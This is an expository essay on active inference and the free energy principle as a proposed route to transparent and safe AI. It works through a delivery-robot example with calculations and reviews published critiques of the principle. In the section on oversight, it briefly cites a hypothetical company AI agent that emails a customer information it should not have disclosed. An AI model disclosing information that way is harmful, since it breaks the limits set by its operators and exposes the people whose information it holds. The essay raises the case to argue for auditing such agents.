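# Active inference as a general principle of purposeful behaviour for understandable and safe AI

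## The question and the ideas it rests on

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that began in neuroscience and that some researchers now use to design artificial agents. In this theory, an agent does all three by keeping its observations close to what its model of the world predicts. Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery is at a junction in a corridor. The charger is in either the left or the right bay, but the robot has no record of which. It turns its camera, picks a side, drives there and docks. An observer would say it was looking for the charger. Active inference gives an exact account of what this "looking for" is, and its proponents say that a robot whose software implemented that account would be easier to understand and safer.

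Purposeful behaviour is usually explained in terms of reward. In reinforcement learning, an engineer gives a robot a numerical score to maximise, with one point for docking, say, and a small deduction for every second of driving. After enough practice, the robot picks the actions with the highest expected total. In active inference, the engineer instead gives the robot a probability distribution over battery readings, in which "charging" is very probable and "not charging" very improbable, and the robot acts to make the probable readings occur. Karl Friston, the London neuroscientist whose work the theory grew from, drew this contrast early on. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) gave a simulated agent the "mountain car" problem, in which a car must climb a hill too steep for its engine. The paper described the goal only as a distribution over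 desired states and reported no need to "invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". A sceptic will answer that a distribution over battery readings is a reward under another name. Considerable mathematics supports that suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether a person finds the distribution easier to read than the score.

The odd step is from predicting to acting. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, gave an example in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose a person who is not holding a cup of tea predicts that they will be holding one in a few seconds. They can remove the mismatch by dropping the prediction, which is what perception does, or by reaching for the cup, which is action. Kulveit thinks neuroscientists now find it fairly uncontroversial that brains predict their sensory input, but still disagree about whether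 the same machinery drives action. Something also has to stop the robot from simply coming to expect a flat battery. The early literature used a "fixed prior" for this, a prediction that no evidence revises, and in the robot the engineer sets it. Kulveit gives the example of a person who is getting cold but does not come to expect a lower body temperature.

### Models, beliefs and surprise

To predict anything, the robot needs a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states. A hidden state is a fact the robot cannot sense directly, such as which bay has the charger. An observation is what the sensors deliver, such as a flash from the charger's infrared beacon. In an example from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), the temperature of a nearby object is the hidden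 state and the feeling of warmth is the observation.

In most work on artificial agents, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations but never the states themselves. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. When the possible states and observations are finite, the whole model consists of a few tables of probabilities, which have standard letters in the field.

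| Table | What it holds | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | A flash on the left has probability 0.9 if the charger is on the left, and 0.2 if it is on the right, because polished doors reflect the beacon |
| B, transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Driving left ends in the left bay 95 times in 100; no action moves the charger |
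| C, preferences | The probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent wants | "Charging" 0.95, "not charging" 0.05 |
| D, initial beliefs | The probability of each state at the start | Left 0.5, right 0.5 |

*From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) adds a fifth table, E, for habits. The lettering is not quite universal. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) uses C for a kind of transition rather than for preferences.

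These tables describe the robot's model, not the corridor. The literature calls the corridor the generative process, and *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) treats A and B as the agent's learned approximations of it. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes the model as a "more or less accurate" replica of the environment. Da Costa and colleagues add that a hidden state in the model may have no counterpart in the world. A person who reads the tables correctly therefore learns the robot's model of the corridor, which can be wrong.

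Suppose the robot now sees a flash on the left. Its model gives "charger on the left, flash on the left" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "charger on the right, flash on the left" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the total probability of a flash on the left is 0.55. Surprise here measures how improbable an observation is. It is the negative logarithm of the observation's probability, which for this flash is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after the flash, called the posterior, which is that the charger is on the left with probability 0.45/0.55 = 0.818.

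The robot could also reach 0.818 by a different route, and that route is the heart of the theory. It needs a way to say how far one set of beliefs is from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does this. For two distributions Q and P over the same states s,

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s)],

which is zero when the two agree and positive when they do not. Write Q(s) for whatever the robot currently believes about the charger and o for the flash. The variational free energy of those beliefs is

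F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)] = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)].

Free energy is surprise plus the distance between the robot's beliefs and the correct posterior. That distance cannot be negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. If the robot ignores the flash and stays at 50/50, its free energy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.10) = 0.857 nats. As its belief in "left" rises from 0.5 to 0.818, free energy falls to its minimum of 0.598, which equals the surprise. If the robot overshoots and becomes certain of "left", free energy rises to 0.799, even though "left" is probably right.

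Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the distance the beliefs have moved from their starting point, and accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under those beliefs. At 50/50 the robot's beliefs have not moved, so complexity is zero and the whole 0.857 is misfit, or negative accuracy. When the belief reaches 0.818, complexity rises to 0.219 and misfit falls to 0.379.

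Perception did not change the surprise, which was fixed at 0.598 once the flash arrived. Better beliefs could only bring free energy closer to that value. To get less surprising observations, the robot has to move. Measured against table C, a reading of "not charging" has a surprise of −ln 0.05, about 3 nats, while "charging" has a surprise of only 0.05, so docking lowers the robot's surprise. Because future readings are not yet available, the robot ranks its policies (sequences of actions) by expected free energy, a score that favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes and plans that gather information.

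With only two states, minimising free energy is unnecessary because Bayes' rule gives the exact answer in one line. Larger models can make the exact calculation infeasible. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of a fairly small model with 80 parameters that can each take 10 values. The exact calculation then sums over 10<sup>80</sup> terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. An agent can look for beliefs with lower free energy without doing that sum. The beliefs it finds are usually approximate, and Da Costa and colleagues point out that one generally cannot know how far the resulting free energy lies above the true surprise.

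Free energy is often confused with prediction error and with thermodynamic free energy. Many accounts say that the agent minimises "prediction error", the difference between the observation it predicted and the one it got. Free energy is more general, and reduces to prediction error for one particular class of models. It is a quantity from information theory, and Friston and colleagues warned in 2009 against confusing it with the thermodynamic one.

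### The principle and the theory of agents

The free energy principle adds a very broad claim about living things, which the ideas so far do not depend on. According to the principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, across a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket, can be described as minimising variational free energy. This is meant to cover cells as well as brains. De Vries claims only that, under suitable assumptions, one can describe such systems *as if* they minimised free energy, which does not require a bacterium to calculate anything.

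Active inference is narrower than the principle. It is the account of perception and action in agents that *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) calls "a family of models premised on" the principle. The robot performs active inference in the most literal sense, because its memory contains tables A to D and its processor does the arithmetic. Da Costa and colleagues also distinguish active inference as a principle from active inference as a process theory, which is a hypothesis about which computations in the brain carry it out.

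These distinctions determine what could count as evidence. An overview on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that the free energy principle is mathematically true given its assumptions, so the sensible question is whether a given system meets them. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) attributes much the same view to Friston, that the principle is a mathematical construct for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. A process theory, however, can be wrong about brains, and a robot design can fail to find the charger. Engineers can also skip the physics by taking what De Vries calls a "low road", which starts from probability theory and arrives at the same agents. They can then build a robot without taking a position on whether the principle applies to bacteria.

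The idea that purposeful behaviour works by closing the gap between a present state and a goal is much older than Friston's work. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, which reduces that gap. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) developed from this work and states that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* places active inference alongside a descendant of this work, William Powers's perceptual control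 theory, which holds that an organism acts to keep its sensory input at an expected level.

*The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* takes a deflationary view of Friston's contribution. It argues that variational free energy alone merely measures dissimilarity, and that the biological content of the principle comes from homeostasis, the upkeep of quantities such as blood sugar within a range. Cyberneticians had already extended homeostasis to complex behaviour, since keeping up one's blood sugar may involve learning to hunt, trade and buy food. That seems fair as history, but it leaves out the robot's explicit model of things it cannot see, which matters most here. The robot closes a gap between two numbers, as a thermostat does, but it uses this model to do so, and a person could in principle look at the model's parts. Friston's free energy account of the brain dates from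 a 2005 paper on the cortex. The 2009 paper applied it to action, and later work extended it to self-organising systems in general. Kulveit, who would welcome something like a physics of agency, suspects that trying to explain everything this way may be too ambitious.

### The argument for safer AI

The case for building AI on active inference has four premises, which different proponents defend in different papers.

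1. The free energy principle covers all purposeful behaviour.
2. Engineers can build capable agents on it.
3. People can read the beliefs and goals of those agents.
4. Readable goals, together with planning that takes uncertainty into account, make the agents safe.

Friston and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one can describe self-organisation in terms of planning, purpose and intentions. Da Costa and colleagues give a reason to expect few exceptions to the principle. Any scheme that optimises an objective becomes a case of minimising surprise if its optimal values are treated as the agent's preferences. But if every objective fits, the principle rules none out, so it is not enough by itself to predict whether a robot will try to charge its battery or block the fire exit.

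De Vries's claim about capable agents has the least support. De Vries considers the theory solid but calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated", with most of the claimed benefits shown only in small experiments. The paper begins with humanoid robot football, where a team of toddlers would probably beat the current world champions. De Vries takes this as a sign that conventional methods are missing something. They may be, but the paper contains no benchmark comparisons, and its active inference football team is described only in outline.

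Proponents are most confident about readability. Albarracin and colleagues contrast active inference with deep neural networks, whose inner workings even their designers struggle to interpret. They write that the factors in a generative model are "explicitly labeled", so a person can read each factor's contribution directly from the model's structure. All seven authors list an affiliation with the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops AI of this kind. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe the chain an observer would follow, from beliefs, through preferences and the scoring of plans, to the chosen policy and the action. The claim clearly holds for the robot at the junction, since anyone can look up that it gave "left" a probability of 0.818 and turned left for that reason. They can do so because an engineer labeled the number "left", but the hidden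 states that a model learns for itself don't come with such labels.

The last premise links understanding an agent to making it safe. Wilson and colleagues argue that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a bad model, and never in its decision mechanism, which always does the same thing. If they are right, investigators would know where to look after an accident, which is useful but not enough to prevent one.

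The four premises do not all depend on one another. A robot with legible tables stays legible even if the free energy principle is false for every bacterium, so the safety case can most easily do without the most ambitious claim in the literature. It needs the other three. Readable agents that cannot do useful work would make nobody safer, because people would keep using the capable, opaque ones.

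### Transparent, predictable, overseen, safe

Advocates of readable AI often move between these four words as though one brought the others with it. None of them does.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can inspect the beliefs, goals and computations that produced an action. A fluent explanation of a robot's action does not by itself provide transparency, because it may not describe what produced the action. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines cases in which a language model's explanation scores well on every measure of quality but is wrong about what it describes.

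Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what the agent will do, especially in a situation it has not met before. Oversight means that people can see what the agent is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Whether the agent accepts correction is a separate matter, called corrigibility. Records are a large part of oversight. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company's AI agent that emails a customer information it should not have disclosed. Somebody then has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who is responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability, which is whether anyone can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, which is whether anyone can make sense of them.

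*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) adopts the definition of safety used in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk. It treats safety and transparency as two dimensions of trustworthiness. In active inference, "risk" means the divergence between the outcomes a plan is expected to bring and the outcomes the agent prefers. A plan can therefore have almost no risk in this second sense and still injure someone.

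The robot can do that while remaining fully transparent. Its table C covers battery readings but not feet, and any engineer who opens the table can see this. Transparency also doesn't make the robot predictable. With four possible moves and a horizon of twenty steps, it has about 1.1 trillion plans to choose from. The choice depends on flashes that have not happened yet, and some designs draw the next action at random from the agent's beliefs about plans. An engineer could therefore read every number in the model and still be unable to say where the robot will be the next day. Nor does transparency ensure oversight, since the robot might work at night, when nobody is watching the log.

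The robot's software could be replaced with a neural network that nobody can interpret. After ten thousand trips on which it went to charge whenever the battery dropped to 20 per cent, the staff could predict it very well, at least in that corridor. A supervisor with a camera feed and a stop button could oversee it. A very low speed limit and padded bumpers would make it about as safe as a machine of that size can be, without making it any more transparent.

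## Whether staying in existence amounts to minimising surprise

The most ambitious premise in the case for safer AI is that the free energy principle covers all purposeful behaviour, because one can describe anything that stays in existence as keeping its own surprise low. If this were a law of nature, active inference would follow from what it is to be an agent, rather than being one engineering method among others. The claim has a derivation, but it became rigorous only later. Lancelot Da Costa, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the principle's mathematical foundations, recalls in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) that, as a master's student working with Friston, he realised the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked those foundations.

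The derivation in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) can be summarised in four steps.

1. A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states. A living cell, for example, stays within a narrow band of temperature and acidity.
2. To be a thing at all, it needs an inside and an outside, with a Markov blanket between them.
3. Inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket, so the typical state of the inside varies with the probable state of the outside. In this sense the inside tracks the outside.
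4. One can therefore *describe* the inside as holding beliefs about the outside, and the whole system as acting to keep its readings probable under those beliefs.

The phrase "can be described as" first appears in the last step, which interprets the earlier ones. Those steps are about probabilities and influences, and are either true or false of a given system. In statistics, the probability that a model gives to the data is the evidence for that model, so low surprise means high evidence. A system that stays in its usual states can then be read as collecting evidence for its own existence, which the philosopher Jakob Hohwy called "self-evidencing". Friston and colleagues write that such a thing "can be construed as" performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference. They also hedge when they put it informally, writing that one can describe this as self-evidencing, in which anything that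 exists "is actively seeking evidence for its existence".

### What a stone minimises

The temperature of a stone in a draughty cellar fluctuates but always drifts back towards 12 degrees. Over a year, the readings form a bell curve with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1. By that curve, surprise is 0.92 nats at 12 degrees and 2.92 nats at 14. The slope of the surprise curve is 2 at 14 degrees and 1 at 13. If the stone cools on average by 1 degree an hour at 14 degrees and by half a degree an hour at 13, its average rate of change at both temperatures is −0.5 times the slope. Its temperature therefore tends to move towards lower surprise, and does so faster where the curve is steeper.

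The general version covers systems with many variables. If a system x changes at an average rate f(x), with random noise on top, and its long-run distribution is p(x), then under suitable assumptions

f(x) = −(Γ + R) ∇S(x), where S(x) = −ln p(x).

Here ∇S is the slope of surprise and Γ is the strength of the noise. R describes circulation, which moves the system around without changing its surprise, like a planet in orbit. Friston and colleagues call this circulation "solenoidal flow", and it causes most of the problems discussed later.

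The stone satisfied the equation without doing anything. The calculation defines surprise by where the stone spends its time, so the stone was bound to end up where surprise is low. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston acknowledge that the mathematics formalises a truism, that on average "systems will do what it is that they do on average".

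Surprise in the derivation also differs somewhat from surprise in the delivery robot example. An engineer chose the robot's table C and gave "charging" a high probability because somebody wants it to happen. In the derivation, a state is probable because the system is often in it, so if a robot spent ten years behind a locked door with a flat battery, "flat battery" would be its least surprising reading.

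The equation also needs a steady long-run distribution, which a growing child doesn't have. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin objects in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer* that a framework of steady-state averages can't easily account for history and individuality. Proponents have since reformulated the principle in terms of whole paths through time, where surprise measures how far a path departs from the expected one. This removes the need for a steady state but doesn't change the truism.

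### When a blanket exists

The membrane is the obvious candidate for a cell's Markov blanket. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, note that a blanket need not be a physical wall. They suggest the retina and eye movements, which together mediate between the visual cortex and an object in view. In the delivery robot, the sensors and motors mediate between the memory and the corridor.

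A Markov blanket can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket. Under the second, which is statistical, the inside gives an observer who knows the blanket's present state no further information about the outside. Early papers treated the second as if it followed automatically from the first.

The statistical condition can fail even though the robot's memory and the charger have never influenced each other directly. Suppose the beacon flashed a minute ago, and now the sensor is dark and the motors are idle. The robot's memory still gives "left" a probability of 0.818, and the charger probably is on the left. An observer who read the memory would therefore learn something about the corridor that they could not learn from the present sensor reading.

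Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved the point for Friston's 2013 version of the theory. They built a system of four numbers, one each for the outside, the sensors, the actuators and the inside. Each number decays towards zero, and every influence the blanket permits has a strength of −2/3. The inside and outside have no direct link, but the system's matrix implies a correlation of about 0.15 between the two when the sensors and actuators are held fixed. The three also found a system in which the inside and outside act on each other directly yet are statistically independent given the blanket.

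Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that "none confound the FEP" (the free energy principle). In their view, the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and much of the criticism was understandable because early papers had not stated this restriction. They worked out a general form for such systems, in which no circulation links the inside and the actuators with the outside and the sensors.

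This repairs the theorem by narrowing the cases it covers. In the strictest case, with no circulation between any of the four parts, Biehl and colleagues show that the parts interact in a chain, in the order outside, sensors, actuators, inside. The sensors can then affect the inside only through the actuators, which makes it doubtful that "sensor" is the right word. Friston and colleagues accept this arrangement as a special case, which they think may be common where interactions are short-range. They liken it to a bacterium whose surface overlies a layer of protein filaments. In their general form, sensors can affect the inside directly.

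To see how many systems qualify, Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems with noise and weak connections, the simplest class they could find with the required dynamics. In these systems, the statistical condition holds to a first approximation, and the leftover dependence grows with the square of the connection strengths. It disappears completely only in special arrangements, such as a one-way loop or values that happen to cancel. It is even harder to keep circulation from crossing the boundaries, because the parts must influence one another symmetrically. A living thing generally does not affect its surroundings exactly as they affect it, and Aguilera and colleagues argue that this asymmetry helps to keep inside and outside different.

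Heins and Da Costa (2022) answered in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* with exact conditions for when limited influence does and does not produce a blanket. They leave open whether such systems are rare, since that depends on which systems one expects to meet. If real interactions are mostly local, nearly all the terms that could break the blanket in a large system are zero, and it holds with high probability. This argument is sensible for a crowd of particles but helps less with a robot that has a useful memory. As Biehl and colleagues point out, when the statistical condition holds exactly, the internal states carry no more information about the outside than the blanket does. A robot that must remember where it saw the charger needs them to carry more. The path version may avoid this problem by comparing whole histories instead of single moments.

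### Whether the inside tracks the outside

Aguilera and colleagues found that in many linear systems, the most likely internal state corresponds to the most likely external state, whether or not the system has a Markov blanket. This correspondence is not enough for inference, since a footprint corresponds to a foot in the same way. The internal state must also change as it would if the system were lowering its free energy.

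The derivation takes all the moments at which the blanket is in a given state, averages the system's rate of change over them, and shows that the average points towards lower free energy. But the system may not move as the average does. For example, a swinging pendulum's average velocity is zero over all the moments at which it hangs straight down, because it is moving left as often as right, yet it is never at rest there. To know which way it is going, one needs to know where it has just been, and averaging discards that information.

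Aguilera and colleagues simulated a small system with two outside variables, two inside variables, one sensor and one actuator. They compared the true course of the most likely outside state with the course that the averaged flow predicts. The prediction behaved like a random walk, while the true course did not. The two diverged even with noise of one part in a thousand. In an even simpler system of two variables, the real motion spirals towards a resting point while the averaged flow points away from it. Aguilera and colleagues compare the principle with the statement that a population of animals maximises its fitness on average, which is of very little use for predicting what any one animal will do next.

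Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these results but deny that they damage the principle. They trace part of the confusion to a 2020 paper whose notation made the rate of change of an average look the same as an average of rates of change. They say the principle never needed the two to be equal. I think the most important concession in the exchange is their statement that the principle "says nothing about whether systems actually do really minimise free energy gradients", or whether people can merely describe them that way. Aguilera and colleagues later narrowed their target too, saying in their reply to the comments, *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics*, that they had examined one of several technical theories in this area.

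Another gap is that nothing guarantees that a system's "beliefs" are any good. Free energy differs from surprise by the distance between those beliefs and the correct posterior, and Biehl and colleagues proved that this distance can be arbitrarily large in systems that meet all the stated conditions. Friston and colleagues answer that the size of the distance does not matter, because if it is the same everywhere, free energy and surprise have the same slope and the system moves identically. They acknowledge, however, that nothing guarantees that the distance is constant. They conclude that self-organisation "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference", and that this reading emerges only on average. They compare this to the way neuroscientists average many recordings to find a brain's response to a sound or a flash.

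The mathematical result is respectable but modest. It concerns an average over many recordings, which an investigator would not have for one accident involving one robot.

### Map and territory

Some philosophers object to the whole style of reasoning. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, as Gomez-Marin recounts their case, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a mathematical tool for studying organisms from a claim about what organisms are. A Markov blanket began as a way to simplify probability calculations. It is a feature of a statistical model, and its location may change if the same animal is modelled with different variables. Treating it as the animal's real edge confuses the model with the animal. Gomez-Marin agrees, and thinks scientists are always tempted to take "as if" descriptions literally.

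Ramstead and colleagues reply that the critics have run two maps together. The scientist has a model of the whole system, inside and outside together. Within that model, the internal states stand in a regular relation to the external ones, so the model represents part of the world as itself behaving like a map. A scientist who says this has confused nothing, any more than a historian who draws a map of where mapmakers lived. They add that a particle need not calculate its trajectory for physicists to describe the trajectory by an equation, and that "what is at stake is an 'as if' description". (A footnote allows that some colleagues defend the stronger view, that physical systems literally infer.)

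I think this answers the charge of confusion, but only by weakening what it means to model something. In their account, one thing models another "in the following very trivial sense": the two interact, so the state of one carries statistical information about the state of the other. They write that the boundary is symmetrical, so the environment is also an agent that models the particle. By that standard, the corridor has beliefs about the robot. Scuff marks on the floor do carry information about where the robot has driven, but nobody who asks to inspect an AI system's beliefs is asking for information of that kind.

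In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston argues that inference can be an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons. He compares this to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere, which describes its movement exactly, "with no approximation", at that scale, although someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that the description of the moon is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He likens the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling into a U-shaped hollow climbs to its starting height on the other side, which is true of an idealised ball without friction. Kirchhoff means the comparison as a compliment, but someone who must find out why a machine hit a pedestrian needs the details that an idealised description leaves out.

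### The tautology objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, calls the free energy principle an unfalsifiable tautology in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, and notes that its proponents agree. Ramstead and colleagues, for example, compare trying to falsify the principle with trying to falsify calculus, and say that only specific models built with it can be wrong.

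Every theorem is a tautology, so being one does not count against the free energy principle. Byrnes's example of a useful theorem is Noether's, by which each symmetry in the laws of physics has a corresponding conserved quantity. Physicists who avoided mentioning it would keep proving it again by accident. Other theorems could be left out without loss. Whatever follows from the free energy principle also follows from its premises, so the principle is useful only if it makes the reasoning easier. Every concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that Byrnes has seen was simpler without it. Byrnes also thinks the principle is an unlikely starting point for explaining curiosity or self-reflection, because it applies equally to people and to bacteria, which have neither.

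Roman Leventov replied point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. Leventov finds the principle attractive because it is general. Nobody knows what architecture the most advanced AI systems will have, so a vocabulary of goals and beliefs that fits all of them could help people reason about alignment in advance. Leventov also offers the DishBrain experiment as a counterexample. Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and, drawing on active inference, gave the cultures structured feedback. They saw apparent learning within five minutes, but not in control conditions.

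The experiment is good evidence that the theory can suggest things worth trying, but it is not evidence for the free energy principle. If the neurons had failed to learn, nobody would have concluded that the principle was false, because it cannot be false. The experiment tested a more specific hypothesis about how neurons respond to feedback. Ramstead and colleagues say much the same when they write that the specific model "does most of the heavy lifting".

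### The thermostat and the weather forecaster

The objection that matters most for AI is about the word "prediction". Byrnes compares an old-fashioned thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. In the thermostat, a metal coil bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heater. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. The supercomputer predicts in the ordinary sense. Somebody has designed it to produce a signal now that matches another signal later.

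Byrnes uses a quiz to show how little the language of active inference helps with the thermostat. What happens if the coil is sticky? What if two thermostats control one heater, which runs only when both call for heat, or when either does? What if the heater can turn on only once an hour? Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a switch can work out the answers, while someone who starts from its "predictions" first has to translate them back into switches. For example, a sticky coil makes the temperature swing more widely. If the two thermostats are set to 18 and 20 degrees, a heater that needs both calls comes on below 18, and a heater that needs only one comes on below 20.

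Leventov answers that control theory works best for machines that engineers have designed, and gives an incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. That is true, and the quiz doesn't show otherwise. Leventov's complaint that Byrnes never defines explicit and implicit prediction is less fair, because the description of the supercomputer comes close to defining the explicit kind.

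The difference between the thermostat and the weather model is clearer when their predictions fail. If the heater breaks and the room falls to 5 degrees, the thermostat goes on "predicting" 20 indefinitely. No part of it represents tomorrow's temperature or registers an error about the future. If forecasters predict 20 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 5, they can compare the two numbers and start the next run from the new data. They can also use the model to work out what would happen if the wind changed, whereas nobody can use the thermostat to work out what would happen if somebody opened a window. Its coil tracks the temperature, as the derivation requires, but only the present temperature.

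The free energy principle applies to both machines, and so it cannot be what separates them. Leventov concedes something close to this. In the path version, the internal states stand for what is happening outside over the same stretch of time, and not for what will happen later. Leventov therefore concludes that the principle "in itself, is not a theory of agency". Active inference adds beliefs about the future, including the preferred future, and Leventov thinks it coherent to call the theory "merely inspired by" the principle rather than derived from it. (Whether a preference should count as a belief about the future at all is a separate dispute.)

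### What an engineer gets from the principle

The derivation starts with a system that already exists and ends with a model that an observer can attribute to it. An engineer has to go the other way, from a model to a system that does not exist yet. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is in itself "just a theoretical exercise", which becomes practical when somebody writes down a generative model and solves the resulting equations of motion. The engineer has to choose that model, because the principle does not supply it, and the choice fixes which steady state the system will head for.

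Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms do not apply to any approach that assumes from the start that the agent minimises free energy. A designer can make that assumption, so active inference can still be used in engineering without facing these criticisms.

This is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes the principle will lead to readable AI. A second delivery robot, run by a neural network that nobody can interpret, might have driven the same corridor for years. It persists, and its memory interacts with the corridor only through its sensors and motors. If the principle applies to the first robot, it very probably applies to this one, and an observer may also describe this robot as inferring the charger's position and gathering evidence for its own existence. But the observer can't use that description to locate the number 0.818 in the network. The number can be found in the first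 robot because an engineer put it in a labelled table.

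## How expected free energy ranks plans

The delivery robot must use the beliefs and preferences in its tables to choose between driving straight into the left bay and waiting at the junction for another flash. In active inference, it ranks its policies by expected free energy, where a lower score is better. If people can read an active inference agent's reasons at all, they will have to read them in this calculation, so it is worth doing one by hand. The formula's origin also matters. Proponents have presented it as a consequence of the free energy principle, but several researchers who work on the theory have concluded that it isn't one.

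### Two readings of one score

For each policy π, the agent's model predicts a distribution over hidden states, Q(s | π), and a distribution over observations, Q(o | π). Table C holds the preferred distribution, written C(o) here, and table A holds P(o | s). Expected free energy is then

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)].

The KL term is risk, the gap between expected and preferred observations, and the other term is ambiguity. H stands for entropy, which here means the average surprise of an observation to someone who already knows the state. A bay where sunlight blinds the robot's camera is ambiguous regardless of what is parked there. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares avoiding ambiguity to losing keys at night and looking first under the streetlight. People usually tell that story as a joke about bad reasoning, and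 it does show a weakness of avoiding ambiguity, because the keys may not be where observations are clearest.

The same score has another reading:

G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o) − I(π).

The sum measures how poorly the predicted observations match the agent's preferences. I(π) is epistemic value, which is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. A good plan therefore brings preferred observations, information, or both.

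The two readings agree because the spread of the predicted observations appears in both. Risk is the expected surprisal of those observations under the agent's preferences, minus their spread. Epistemic value is the spread minus ambiguity, because varied observations are informative only to the extent that the variation comes from the state rather than from noise. Adding ambiguity to risk therefore gives the expected surprisal minus epistemic value.

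Both parts are measured in nats, so the formula fixes how much of one makes up for a loss in the other. One bit of information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so an agent will accept an observation that is half as probable under its preferences in return for one bit. Da Costa and colleagues point out that both parts have long histories, the preference part as expected utility and the information part as the standard way of choosing an experiment in Bayesian statistics. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes the combination as optimal in both senses. This is generous, because the plan with the best total need not be the best on either part.

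The formula rewards any information about hidden states, whether or not it is useful. If the robot's model had a hidden state for the colour of the carpet in the left bay, a detour to look at the carpet would have epistemic value. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only information about the observations the agent has preferences over, which would exclude the carpet's colour. Many versions also add a term called novelty, for information about the tables themselves. For example, if the robot is unsure how often polished doors reflect the beacon, novelty favours plans that would help it find out.

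### The planning loop

An agent of this kind goes round the same loop at every step.

1. It infers the present state by lowering the variational free energy of its beliefs, as the robot did when the flash moved it from 0.5 to 0.818.
2. For each policy, it uses table B to predict the states that would follow and table A to predict the observations.
3. It calculates the expected free energy of each step and adds up the steps.
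4. It gives each policy a probability proportional to e<sup>−G</sup>. This operation is called a softmax. A difference of 0.693 nats makes one policy twice as probable as another. Some versions also include a term for habits.
5. It adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with the same action, and acts.
6. It takes in the new observation and, if it is still learning, adjusts its tables.

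In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent takes the most probable action. They draw an action at random only when modelling the behaviour of people and animals.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* shows the loop learning. Its simulated agents started in a T-shaped maze with a preference for one tile and no knowledge of where their moves would take them. They had 100 attempts of four steps each and compared up to 64 policies. Ten agents knew which moves they had made. All ten failed in the first six attempts, but from the 33rd onwards they nearly always reached the tile. Another ten had to infer their past moves from what they saw, and all of them succeeded from the 36th attempt onwards. However, the maze was tiny and its states were fully visible.

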